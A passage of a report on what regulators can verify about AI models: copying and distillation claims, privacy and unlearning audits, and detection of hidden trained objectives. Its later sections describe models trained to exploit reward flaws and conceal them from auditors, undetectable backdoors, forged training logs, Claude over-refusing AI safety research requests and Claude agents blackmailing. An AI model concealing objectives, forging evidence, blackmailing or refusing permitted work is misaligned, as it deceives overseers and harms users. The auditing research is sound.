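Huawei published the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on 30 June 2025. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), alleged "upcycling", which means copying a conventional model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts model and then continuing to train it.

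Yoon and colleagues compared models using the four tables of attention weights in each layer, which control how a model combines information from different tokens. They calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each table, which gave each model four curves running from the first layer to the last. They then rescaled the curves to the same average and spread and calculated the correlation between the two models' curves. If the standard deviations in three successive layers were 0.020, 0.024 and 0.022 in one model and 0.040, 0.048 and 0.044 in the other, the correlation would be exactly 1, even if the models had no weights in common.

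The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four tables, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also showed that an earlier Qwen model had kept similar curves after Alibaba openly upcycled it. They concluded that Huawei had copied Qwen and that the company's reported training on 13 trillion tokens hadn't erased the pattern.

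Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this on 5 July. It said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). HonestAGI had also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei replied that some basic components drew on open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but a developer can reuse code and still train its own weights. A former employee reportedly supported the accusation (ETO, *China's AI Action Plan*, 2025). The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy.

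The correlation is suspicious, but it's weaker evidence than a match between individual weights. Each curve has only one point per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so the curves contain few independent data points. Twelve models also make only 66 pairs, too few to show that a score of 0.927 almost never happens by chance.

Later evaluations of the statistic had mixed results. Zhang and Goldstein found that it detected 99.2% of derived models at a 1% false positive rate on a benchmark of derived and unrelated models. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) found that the statistic also gave high scores to models with a shared base, but often couldn't distinguish independent models from different-sized models in the same series. A high score is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the benchmark's false positive rate is not the probability that Huawei is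 innocent.

Both sets of weights were public, so investigators could compare them directly instead of relying on curves. Zhang and Goldstein's method, which matches weights, correctly identified two models that Alibaba had openly upcycled. In a February 2026 version of their paper, they still listed Pangu as a model of unclear origin.

### Accusations of distillation

In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation, but it didn't publish it. In February 2026 OpenAI told a US congressional committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13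 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

A released model's answers can't show whether its developer collected another model's outputs deliberately or found them online. DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes called itself ChatGPT, but the web contains many of ChatGPT's answers, so a model can pick up this habit without its developer ever querying OpenAI's service. While its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 was under review, DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train its base model would have included some AI-generated text.

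Anthropic's accusation rests mainly on its own server records, such as IP addresses and details of the requests. Such records can show that a group of accounts sent millions of similar questions, and sometimes who controlled the accounts, but not how the answers were used, since companies also query rivals' models to compare them with their own. The reported volumes are large enough to matter for fine-tuning. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 and its base model to fine-tune smaller open models, fewer than the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot or MiniMax but more than it attributed to DeepSeek.

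Anthropic published totals and a description of its methods but not the logs, so outsiders have to trust a competitor's account of who was behind the traffic. A regulator could ask for the logs and search the accused company's training files for the answers they contain. A provider could also prepare evidence by watermarking its answers.

### What outsiders can establish

If both sets of weights are public, outsiders can establish with a negligible chance of error that two models share starting weights, unless the developer has disguised the copy. If the suspect model's weights are private, an accuser that has its own training text in the order it was used can still get very strong evidence that the models are connected. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested this method on models that other developers had built from the original's weights, so they didn't show whether it can distinguish those models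 from distilled ones. A regulator that can see only a model's text answers can gather enough evidence to justify asking for records, but the error rates measured on small open models may not hold for large commercial ones.

Outsiders can't currently establish from a released model alone that a developer distilled a particular company's model. Li cites Shadow-MoE, a method that detected distillation with more than 94% accuracy in experiments, but anyone making a real accusation would also have to rule out a shared public dataset and other teacher models as explanations.

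Independent training is harder to prove from outside than copying or distillation. A tester would expect to find no match if the model was trained independently, but also if it was distilled, and sometimes if it was a well-disguised copy. If an accused developer kept its initial weights and regular checkpoints, it could let an inspector rerun parts of the training and check whether they lead to the released model.

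## Checking privacy and data-deletion claims

Developers sometimes claim that one person's data had almost no effect on a model. They may say that they trained it with differential privacy or removed the person's data after an erasure request. As with extraction tests, finding traces of the data can refute such a claim, but finding none doesn't confirm it.

### What differential privacy promises

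Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. In the standard definition, given by Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ only by one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

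P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Suppose training without Maria's data has a 1% chance of producing a model that correctly completes "Maria's phone number is". With ε = 1, adding her data can raise that chance to at most 2.7% plus δ, an allowance for rare failures that researchers often set to about 10^-5. With ε = 10, the limit is 22,000%, which doesn't restrict the chance because it is above 100%.

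Developers usually get this guarantee from DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. At each step, the training program takes a random batch of records and calculates each one's gradient, the direction in which that record would push the weights. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, averages all the gradients and adds random noise. Developers then use a mathematical proof to bound how much the noisy averages from all the steps could reveal about any one record. The resulting ε is an upper bound, so the procedure may be more private than the proof shows.

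This ε describes the training procedure and can't be determined from the weights. Suppose two hospitals each have 412 patients with a disease, and both publish the number 415. The first added random noise, with each further step away from the true count half as likely as the last. It had a 1 in 24 chance of publishing 415, which would have been 1 in 48 with one patient fewer. Removing one patient changes the probability of publishing any given number by at most a factor of two, so ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The second hospital always adds three. Anyone who knows this rule and the other 411 cases can work out that the last patient has the disease, so no finite ε applies. Two developers could likewise release identical weights even though only one used a private procedure.

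### How an auditor gets a lower bound on ε

To audit a training procedure, an auditor picks a record that a model is likely to memorise, trains many models with it and many without it, and runs a membership test on each. Researchers call the planted record a canary, like the random strings that publishers can hide in articles. If S is the set of models that the test flags, the two probabilities in the definition are the test's detection probability (or true positive rate, TPR) and its false positive rate (FPR). So TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and therefore

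ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives a second bound in the same way from the models that the test doesn't flag. The auditor can use whichever bound is higher.

Suppose the auditor trains 500 models with the canary and 500 without it, and the test flags 300 of the first group and 20 of the second. The rates are 60% and 4%, which suggests that ε is at least ln 15 ≈ 2.7. But some of that could be luck. Auditors allow for it with Clopper–Pearson limits, which show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the observed one. With a 2.5% risk of error on each limit, the detection probability is at least 55.6% and the false positive rate at most 6.1%. For δ = 10^-5, the auditor can be 95% confident that

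ε ≥ ln((0.556 − 0.00001) / 0.061) ≈ 2.2.

The second bound gives only about 0.7. If the developer claimed ε = 2, its proof or code is probably wrong, but the audit doesn't contradict a claim of ε = 8.

An audit that doesn't allow for luck can produce absurd results. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), which uses audits to expose flawed implementations, gives the example of a test with one correct detection and no false alarms. The raw ratio is infinite, but two more trials could bring the bound down to zero. Auditors also need to choose the test's threshold on one group of models and measure its error rates on another, as *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) requires. Otherwise they will tend to choose a threshold that worked well by chance.

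The number of models limits what an audit can show. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, calculate that with 500 models of each kind and 99% confidence, even a perfect test establishes only that ε is at least 4.54. By the same method, refuting a claim of ε = 8 would take about 16,000 models of each kind, which is not feasible for large language models.

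### Audits with many training runs

Jagielski and colleagues planted records that push the weights in the direction where they otherwise vary least, so that even a small push stands out. Their lower bounds on ε for DP-SGD were about ten times as high as those from earlier methods, and within about a factor of ten of the proved upper bound.

Later auditors narrowed the gap, partly by taking more control over training. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) uses the known structure of DP-SGD to get close bounds from few training runs, and encourages developers to check their own code this way. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, report that audits can come within about 30% of the proved ε when the auditor dictates the canary's gradient, which a real attacker could rarely do.

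Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used only black-box access to the trained models, but they chose the starting weights to make a record's influence as visible as possible. At a proved ε of 10, their audit estimates of ε were 7.21 for models trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 6.95 for models trained on 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. On the full datasets, the estimates fell to 6.48 and 4.96.

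Modi and colleagues trained 400 models for each audit, half of them with the canary, and tested only the final models. They used ordinary starting weights, and their canaries were altered or mislabelled images. At a proved ε of 10, their estimates of ε ranged from 0.47 to 3.46. The gap between 3.46 and 10 could mean that the proof is too pessimistic for this situation or that better canaries exist, and the audit can't show which explanation is right.

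Even these estimates may be too high to count as strict lower bounds. Modi and colleagues used two common shortcuts to get more out of a limited number of models, and they show that these shortcuts can inflate the result. They report that Annamalai and De Cristofaro used the same ones. A regulator that wanted to fine a developer for a false privacy claim would need to recalculate the bound without the shortcuts.

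### Audits with a single training run

Steinke and colleagues avoid repeated training by planting many canaries at once. They flip a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, train one model, and then guess which canaries were included. They can skip canaries they are unsure about. If the training procedure is differentially private with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

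For example, an auditor prepares 1,000 canaries, guesses the 100 clearest cases and gets 90 right. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to ε ≈ 2.2. Allowing for luck, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true accuracy is at least 83.6%, which gives ε ≥ 1.6.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Steinke and colleagues got a lower bound of 1.8 when the proof gave an upper bound of 4. They call this a white-box audit, in the sense that the auditor sees the weights throughout training. A regulator with only the released weights has less information.

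*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) improved the guesses with stronger membership tests and raised the bound by up to three times in some cases. But *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that for some procedures the bound doesn't seem to approach the true ε, however much evidence the auditor collects. With many runs, the bound would eventually approach the true ε, given the right pair of datasets.

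| Audit | What the auditor saw | Proved ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinke and colleagues, one run | Weights throughout training | 4 | 1.8 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, full datasets | Outputs of the final model, with specially chosen starting weights | 10 | 4.96–6.48 |
| Modi and colleagues | Final model | 10 | 0.47–3.46 |
| Modi and colleagues, with outliers filtered out | Final model | 10 | 0–0.69 |

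All these figures come from small image classifiers. For a large language model, a single-run audit is the only practical kind, and the developer would have to let the auditor plant canaries before training starts. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes an audit without any training run. But without coin flips, an auditor needs another way to find comparable records that the developer didn't use, and the same difficulty undermines membership inference.

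### Why a low result doesn't certify privacy

Differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, every person and every set of results, but an auditor can test only a few. *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2026) shows that, for a related measure of privacy, an auditor can calculate a lower bound without assuming anything about the procedure, but can't get a useful upper bound without further assumptions.

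Auditors can easily miss rare privacy failures. Suppose a faulty training program copies a customer's file into the model once in every 100,000 runs, and the developer claims differential privacy with a δ of one in a million. An auditor who trains 1,000 models has a 99% chance of missing the fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor would need to train about 300,000 models. If the developer claims δ = 0, even a rarer fault would make the claim false, so no fixed number of runs is enough.

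Gilbert and McMillan studied this problem in 2018 for testers who can run an algorithm but don't know how it works. Jagielski and colleagues summarise their result as showing that determining the exact privacy level this way is "prohibitively expensive". Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024) draw the same lesson for regulators in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, saying that privacy violations are hard to estimate from a trained model without access to its training procedure. Gilbert and McMillan's testers can run the algorithm repeatedly, while a regulator holding one released model has the result of only a single run.

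An auditor may also use the wrong test. HAMP, a defence without a privacy proof, replaces a model's confidence scores with scores from random images while keeping its predicted labels. This leaves little information for a test that relies on confidence. Modi and colleagues repeated an attack that uses only the labels. The attack checks whether the model still classifies an image correctly after small shifts and flips, and it detected 28.5% of planted records at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

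Developers can also lower the audited ε without changing the proved one. Modi and colleagues modified DP-SGD so that it regularly drops the records with the largest gradients, up to 10% of the training data in total. The proof still holds because each record's score depends only on that record and the model, so datasets that differ by one record still differ by at most one after filtering. The audited ε fell to between 0 and 0.69, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They accept that either the training has become more private or current audits have a blind spot. Whichever is right, a regulator that set a limit on audited ε would reward developers for filtering out the auditor's canaries.

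### Refuting a privacy claim from outside

An outsider can sometimes refute a claim with one released model and no help from the developer. Suppose a news site hid a nine-digit canary in one article, and the model reproduces it when given the article's text. Without the article, the chance of this would be one in a billion. If the developer's claim of ε = 10 and δ = 10^-5 is true, the probability is still at most

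22,026 / 10^9 + 10^-5 ≈ 0.003%.

The claim is therefore almost certainly false. This reasoning works even though ε = 10 is a weak privacy guarantee, because the number is so hard to guess.

The calculation assumes the article appears only once in the training data. Differential privacy gives a much weaker guarantee for several copies, because ε is multiplied by the number of copies. With two copies the limit rises from 0.003% to about 70%, so the same evidence would prove nothing. A publisher would therefore have to use a different number for each article and watch for reposts.

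### What certified unlearning guarantees

The surest way to delete a record from a model is to train a new model without it. Researchers call this exact unlearning. Developers can reduce the computation needed by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. Then they need to retrain only the model that used the record. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing weights, for example by subtracting the updates that the record caused. This takes less computation, but it may miss the record's effects on later updates.

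Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a mathematical guarantee. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, define it by comparing the adjusted model with one trained without the deleted data. If A is the training procedure, R the unlearning procedure, D the full dataset and F the deleted part, then for every set H of possible models

P[R(A(D)) ∈ H] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D without F) ∈ H] + δ,

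and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the adjusted model has exactly the same distribution as a retrained one. The ε again belongs to a procedure, and Lin and colleagues point out that an auditor can't observe it directly.

A developer that trained with differential privacy can meet this definition for one person without changing the model, because that person's data hardly affected it. But the guarantee weakens with each request. If the developer trained with ε = 1 and ten people ask for deletion, leaving the model unchanged guarantees only ε = 10.

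In Lin and colleagues' model, the performance lost through unlearning is inversely proportional to ε and grows with the square of the share of data deleted. The formula comes from theory about simpler models, so its exact numbers may not apply to neural networks, but it explains why a developer might delete less thoroughly than it claims. Lin and colleagues use it to analyse inspections and fines.

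Auditors can test an unlearning procedure much as they would test a private training procedure. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) calculates a lower bound on ε from how many hidden random choices an auditor guesses correctly. The bound rises as the auditor makes more guesses, then falls once too many of the guesses are uncertain.

*Forget Unlearning* shows that even full retraining can leave information behind when people delete their data in response to a published model. For example, one man's record might cause a model to reveal that his street has a high rate of some illness. His neighbours withdraw their data, and then he does too. The model is retrained without his record, but the absence of data from his street still reveals something about him.

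### The forging argument

Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that the weights can't show whether a developer has deleted a record, because training on other data could have produced the same weights. Each training step moves the weights by a fraction of the average gradient over a batch of records, and different batches can have the same average.

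Suppose a model has one weight, currently 1.0, and the next batch has three records with gradients of 2, 4 and 9. Their average is 5, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight moves to 0.5. The owner of the third record then asks for deletion. The developer finds three other records with gradients of 4, 5 and 6, which also average 5, and claims it used those instead. Either batch would move the weight to 0.5, so the weight alone doesn't show which one the developer used.

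Thudi and colleagues extend this to training logs. A developer can log the weights at each step and the batch that produced the next step, so a verifier can repeat the calculation. The verifier has to accept small differences because computers don't always round numbers the same way. A dishonest developer can keep the logged weights but replace every batch that contained the record with a forged batch that doesn't. If each replacement gives nearly the same update, the log passes the check even though the model hasn't changed.

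Large batches make forging easier because their average gradients vary less. If individual gradients have variance σ², the chance that the average of b random gradients is at least t away from its expected value is at most σ²/(bt²). With σ = 1, t = 0.1 and b = 10,000, that is 1%, so two such batches will almost always have averages within 0.2 of each other. Thudi and colleagues prove that, however small the verifier's tolerance, a developer who can choose the batch size and keep collecting similar data can extend almost any dataset until entirely different data could forge it.

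They also tried forging on LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits. They assembled random batches without the deleted record and kept the batch whose update came closest to the real update. The error was below 10^-4, and about 10^-6 when the batches were large enough.

They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure. To support a claim that it has unlearned data, a developer has to show, in a way an outsider can check, that it ran a suitable procedure. Pointing to the final weights, or even to a plausible log, isn't enough.

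The argument concerns what is possible, not what is likely. A model that reproduces a random nine-digit number could have learned it from other data, but the odds are a billion to one against. A regulator can therefore still show that a record's influence remains, but a developer can't use the weights to show that it is gone.

### How closely forgeries match

A verifier with the original hardware, software and random seeds can require a rerun of a training step to match the original exactly. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced a given training step. These conditions held at every checkpoint sampled in its experiments.

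Without the original hardware, the verifier has to tolerate some error. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors in honest recalculations with those of existing forging methods. For LeNet, honest errors were about 10^-8 on the same type of chip and 10^-7 on a different one. When a forger had to replace every record in a batch, the forgery's error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in most number formats. In bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, it was about 100 times as large.

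Replacing a single record is easier because the rest of the batch stays the same. The forgery's error in this case ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times that of an honest recalculation. But in bfloat16, with one record in a batch of 100 replaced, some forgeries had no more error than honest recalculations. Records that the model already predicted well were the easiest to replace, because their gradients were small.

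This last case is the most relevant to language models. Developers commonly train them in bfloat16 with very large batches and use most documents only about once. A forger might therefore have to replace only one document in one step, whereas in Suliman and colleagues' experiments each record appeared in every pass through the data. Their largest model had fewer than six million weights, so their finding that forgeries are usually easy to spot may not hold for large language models.

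Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. Even with settings that made repeated runs on the same chip identical, switching to another type of chip produced errors of about 10^-6. A verifier that allowed errors only up to 10^-8 would reject an honest developer who had used a different type of chip. A verifier that allowed errors up to 10^-6 might accept the best forgeries that Thudi and colleagues made.

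*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) calculates how much of the space of possible data could serve as a forgery. For records described by d numbers, under certain assumptions, this share shrinks at least as fast as t^((d−r)/2), where t is the tolerance and r is a number smaller than d that depends on the model. With d = 100, r = 2 and t = 0.01, the expression is 10^-98. Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would need very unusual records, which a verifier could spot with statistical tests. Such tests help only if the tolerance is strict. Thudi and colleagues built their forgeries from ordinary images in the same dataset, so a verifier would have found nothing unusual.

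These results weaken the claim that even a complete log can't establish deletion. With the original set-up, a verifier could probably catch every forging method published so far. A regulator who has only the released weights can't run these checks, because each one needs the intermediate weights and the batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a way to check the procedure without the developer handing over the data. The developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The scheme also includes protection against forged batches.

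### Deletion failures that remain detectable

Deletion has most clearly failed when a model still reproduces a deleted passage that is too long or too random to guess, whatever the developer's log contains. A regulator with the weights can search for such passages more thoroughly than a customer can, because it can run the model without the developer's filters.

People can also prepare a test before they ask for deletion, such as planting a backdoor, which Lin and colleagues list as one option. A group of users might add a secret mark to their photos and label all of them "cat", so that the model learns to call any marked photo a cat. Suppose a model that never saw these photos would label 10% of marked photos as cats. If the model still labels 30 of 50 new marked photos as cats after the claimed deletion, chance can't explain it. A result of 7 out of 50 would be useless as evidence, because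 a model trained without the users' photos would label at least that many as cats about 23% of the time.

If a developer publishes its weights and says it has adjusted them, anyone can compare the old and new files. If the files are identical, the statement is false, but any difference between them could come from an unrelated update.

Auditors can catch a faulty unlearning procedure if the developer lets them run it on test data. If the audited ε is higher than the certified one, the certificate is wrong. But the audit doesn't show whether the developer ran the procedure for a particular person who asked for deletion.

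Checking whether a developer still stores the original data is much easier, because an inspector can search its databases. Lin and colleagues cite Everalbum and Clearview AI, which both kept personal data after people asked them to delete it. Such a search can give a definite answer about the stored files, but not about a model the company already trained on them.

Regulators can also wrongly suspect an honest developer. If a woman's address appears both in her deleted account and on a public web page that stayed in the training data, a model properly retrained without her account may still output the address. A canary (a unique string planted in her account before the original training) would have avoided this confusion.

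## Finding objectives and behaviours instilled in training

Developers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make models behave in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests or staying neutral on politics. To check the objective a developer documents under the EU AI Act, a regulator has to infer how the model was trained from the released model's behaviour. This works only if nothing else would have produced the same behaviour.

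### Four explanations for one refusal

Suppose a chatbot won't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The model may know little about it because the pretraining text hardly mentioned it, or the developer may have fine-tuned the model to refuse. Alternatively, the company running the service may forbid the topic in a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions added to every conversation, or a separate program may block answers that contain certain words. Customers see much the same refusal in all four cases, although system prompts and filters involve no training.

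| Possible cause | Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Ask the question without the hidden instructions | The weights, or the company's cooperation |
| Output filter | Compare the model's raw answer with what customers see | The weights, or the company's cooperation |
| Fine-tuning | Ask the base model (the model before fine-tuning) the same question | The base model |
| Pretraining data | Check whether the base model already behaves this way, then search the data | The base model and the training data |

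DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone can run the model without the company's system prompt or filter. Any refusals that remain must come from the weights. *R1dacted* (2025) studied this built-in censorship using 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor. DeepSeek's V3 model censored only about 13% of the same prompts. DeepSeek built both models on the same base, so pretraining data alone can't explain the gap. But the comparison exaggerates the gap, because the prompts were selected for R1's refusals, not V3's.

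R1 also seems to have learned about many of the topics it avoids. For 99 heavily censored topics, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) counted the relevant keywords in R1's answers and in the reasoning it writes before answering. The reasoning contained significantly more of these keywords for nearly all the topics. Reasoning is often longer than the answer, so harmless topics might show some of this gap too. Still, a model must have learned something about an event to discuss it in its reasoning.

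*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how one group removed the weights most closely associated with R1's censorship. The group reported that the edited model answered sensitive political questions and kept most of its performance on other tests. Outsiders can't do such experiments on a closed model, or tell which behaviour comes from the model and which from the filter. A regulator could ask the company to switch off the filter and the system prompt, but would have to trust that it had done so.

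### Comparing base models with chat models

Political slant is harder to trace than refusals. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven base models with their chat versions, using multiple-choice questions in English, French and Chinese. The models came from seven laboratories in the United States, France and China. The study found that geopolitical bias entered during post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining) and that the question's language could amplify it.

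*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in American party politics. On questions from a large election survey, the base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B were near the political centre, while their chat versions were close to strong Democrats.

A score near the centre doesn't show that a base model is neutral, because a model that chose between liberal and conservative answers at random would also score there. The three base models gave a nearly even mix of the two and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter. The researchers excluded a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because its answers depended entirely on the order of the options. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found that fine-tuning moved models to the left, but its estimates for base models were very uncertain because those models gave poor answers.

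Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found evidence that the slant starts before fine-tuning. All the open training datasets they examined leaned left, and the political stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' behaviour. The correlation was already present in most base models. The findings may be compatible, because pretraining could give a model a slant that multiple-choice questions don't reliably bring out, and fine-tuning could then make it consistent. In that case, a regulator who compared only the two test scores would wrongly attribute the whole slant to fine-tuning.

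Even when a behaviour clearly comes from fine-tuning, the developer may not have intended it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes unusually frequent refusals of requests about AI safety research. Anthropic traced them to an imbalance between safety datasets, which made the model refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. An outsider might have suspected that Anthropic had trained its models to obstruct such research. They could have discovered the effect of style by rewriting prompts, but only someone with the training data could have connected it to the imbalance. Anthropic also believes that blackmail by Claude models acting as agents came from pretraining and that later training didn't suppress it enough.

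### A blind audit of a hidden objective

Researchers can test auditing methods by training a secret objective into a model and asking other people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They began by writing documents about 52 invented flaws in the reward models that grade answers in reinforcement learning. One supposed flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They then trained a model on these documents, much as in pretraining.

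The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 flaws described in the documents. The model also started to exploit the other five, which had appeared only in the documents. It had therefore learned to do whatever it had been taught that reward models like, rather than just 47 separate habits. Finally, the researchers trained the model not to reveal this objective when questioned.

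Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find it.

The successful teams questioned the model in unusual ways, searched its training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. These components pointed towards flaws in reward models, and the data searches found the invented documents.

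The result suggests that deeper access helps, but four teams are too few to show this reliably. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The fourth team lacked the weights and the data, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Searching the data was probably easier than in a real investigation, because the documents described the flaws in plain English. Investigators would find no such documents if a developer had rewarded the wrong behaviour by accident.

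### Detection rates in a larger benchmark

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour, they trained two models on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model not to admit to the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

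The auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
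| Chat, plus answers whose opening words the tester had written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus messages the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus the model's continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. One reason is that the agent often didn't use the techniques. For example, it never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the audits that offered it.

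Having a model write the user's side of a conversation can expose its training data. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else, which ordinary chat rarely revealed. When these models wrote the user's turns, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as in their training examples. The auditing agent then compared how the models treated people from different laboratories, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one such model and 14 of 16 of another.

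How a behaviour was trained in affected audit success at least as much as the choice of tool. Plain-text continuation succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits for the two groups of models trained on documents, but in only about 31% on average for those trained on conversations. For models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A regulator wouldn't know which of these cases a commercial model resembled, so it couldn't say how likely its audit was to succeed.

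White-box tools helped less than the result of Marks and colleagues might suggest. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders helped in one case, raising detection of opposition to AI regulation from 1 audit in 16 to 8, but two black-box techniques reached 15. The auditing agent was fairly weak, so the benchmark doesn't show that regulators can do without access to the weights.

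The best black-box techniques require a tester to write the start of the model's answer, remove the chat format or make the model write the user's turn. Many commercial services don't let customers do this, but a regulator could ask for these functions without asking for the weights.

A regulator can't treat these success rates as detection probabilities, because the agent always made ten guesses and even a successful audit could contain nine false accusations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the changes meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have. An audit can suggest what to look for, but before accusing a developer, a regulator needs a separate test on new prompts, with unmodified models for comparison.

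Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant hidden behaviours that no efficient test will find.

### Traces that fine-tuning leaves inside a model

A regulator with the weights from before and after fine-tuning can compare how the two models process the same text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fed 10,000 ordinary web texts to both versions of a model. They recorded the middle layer's activations (the numbers a model calculates as it processes text) for the first five tokens of each text, subtracted one version's from the other's, and averaged the differences.

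They then translated the average difference into the words it most resembled, and added an enlarged copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote. In one case, the fine-tuning documents contained false facts about baking cakes. The translated words included "culinary", and when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a cake-baking method. The web texts had nothing to do with baking, so the difference came from the fine-tuning.

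Minder and colleagues gave these clues to an AI agent and tested it on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. With the clues and five questions to each model, the agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 questions but no clues identified it in 39%. The clues helped proportionally more with details, such as the particular false facts. The agent with clues scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of models, and the agent without them did so on 1%.

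The method also worked when the fine-tuned model was compared with the original base model, so a regulator might not need the version from just before the last stage of training. But the method does need some earlier version, which a developer of closed models could withhold.

The main limitation is that all the models had been fine-tuned on very uniform data. If every example is about cakes, a model can do slightly better by always favouring cake-related text, and the method detects this constant bias. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Companies train their main models on such mixtures, so the 91% is probably a poor guide to how often a regulator would find an objective in a commercial model. A developer could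 also add unrelated text deliberately, though in some experiments this made the model learn the intended facts less well.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

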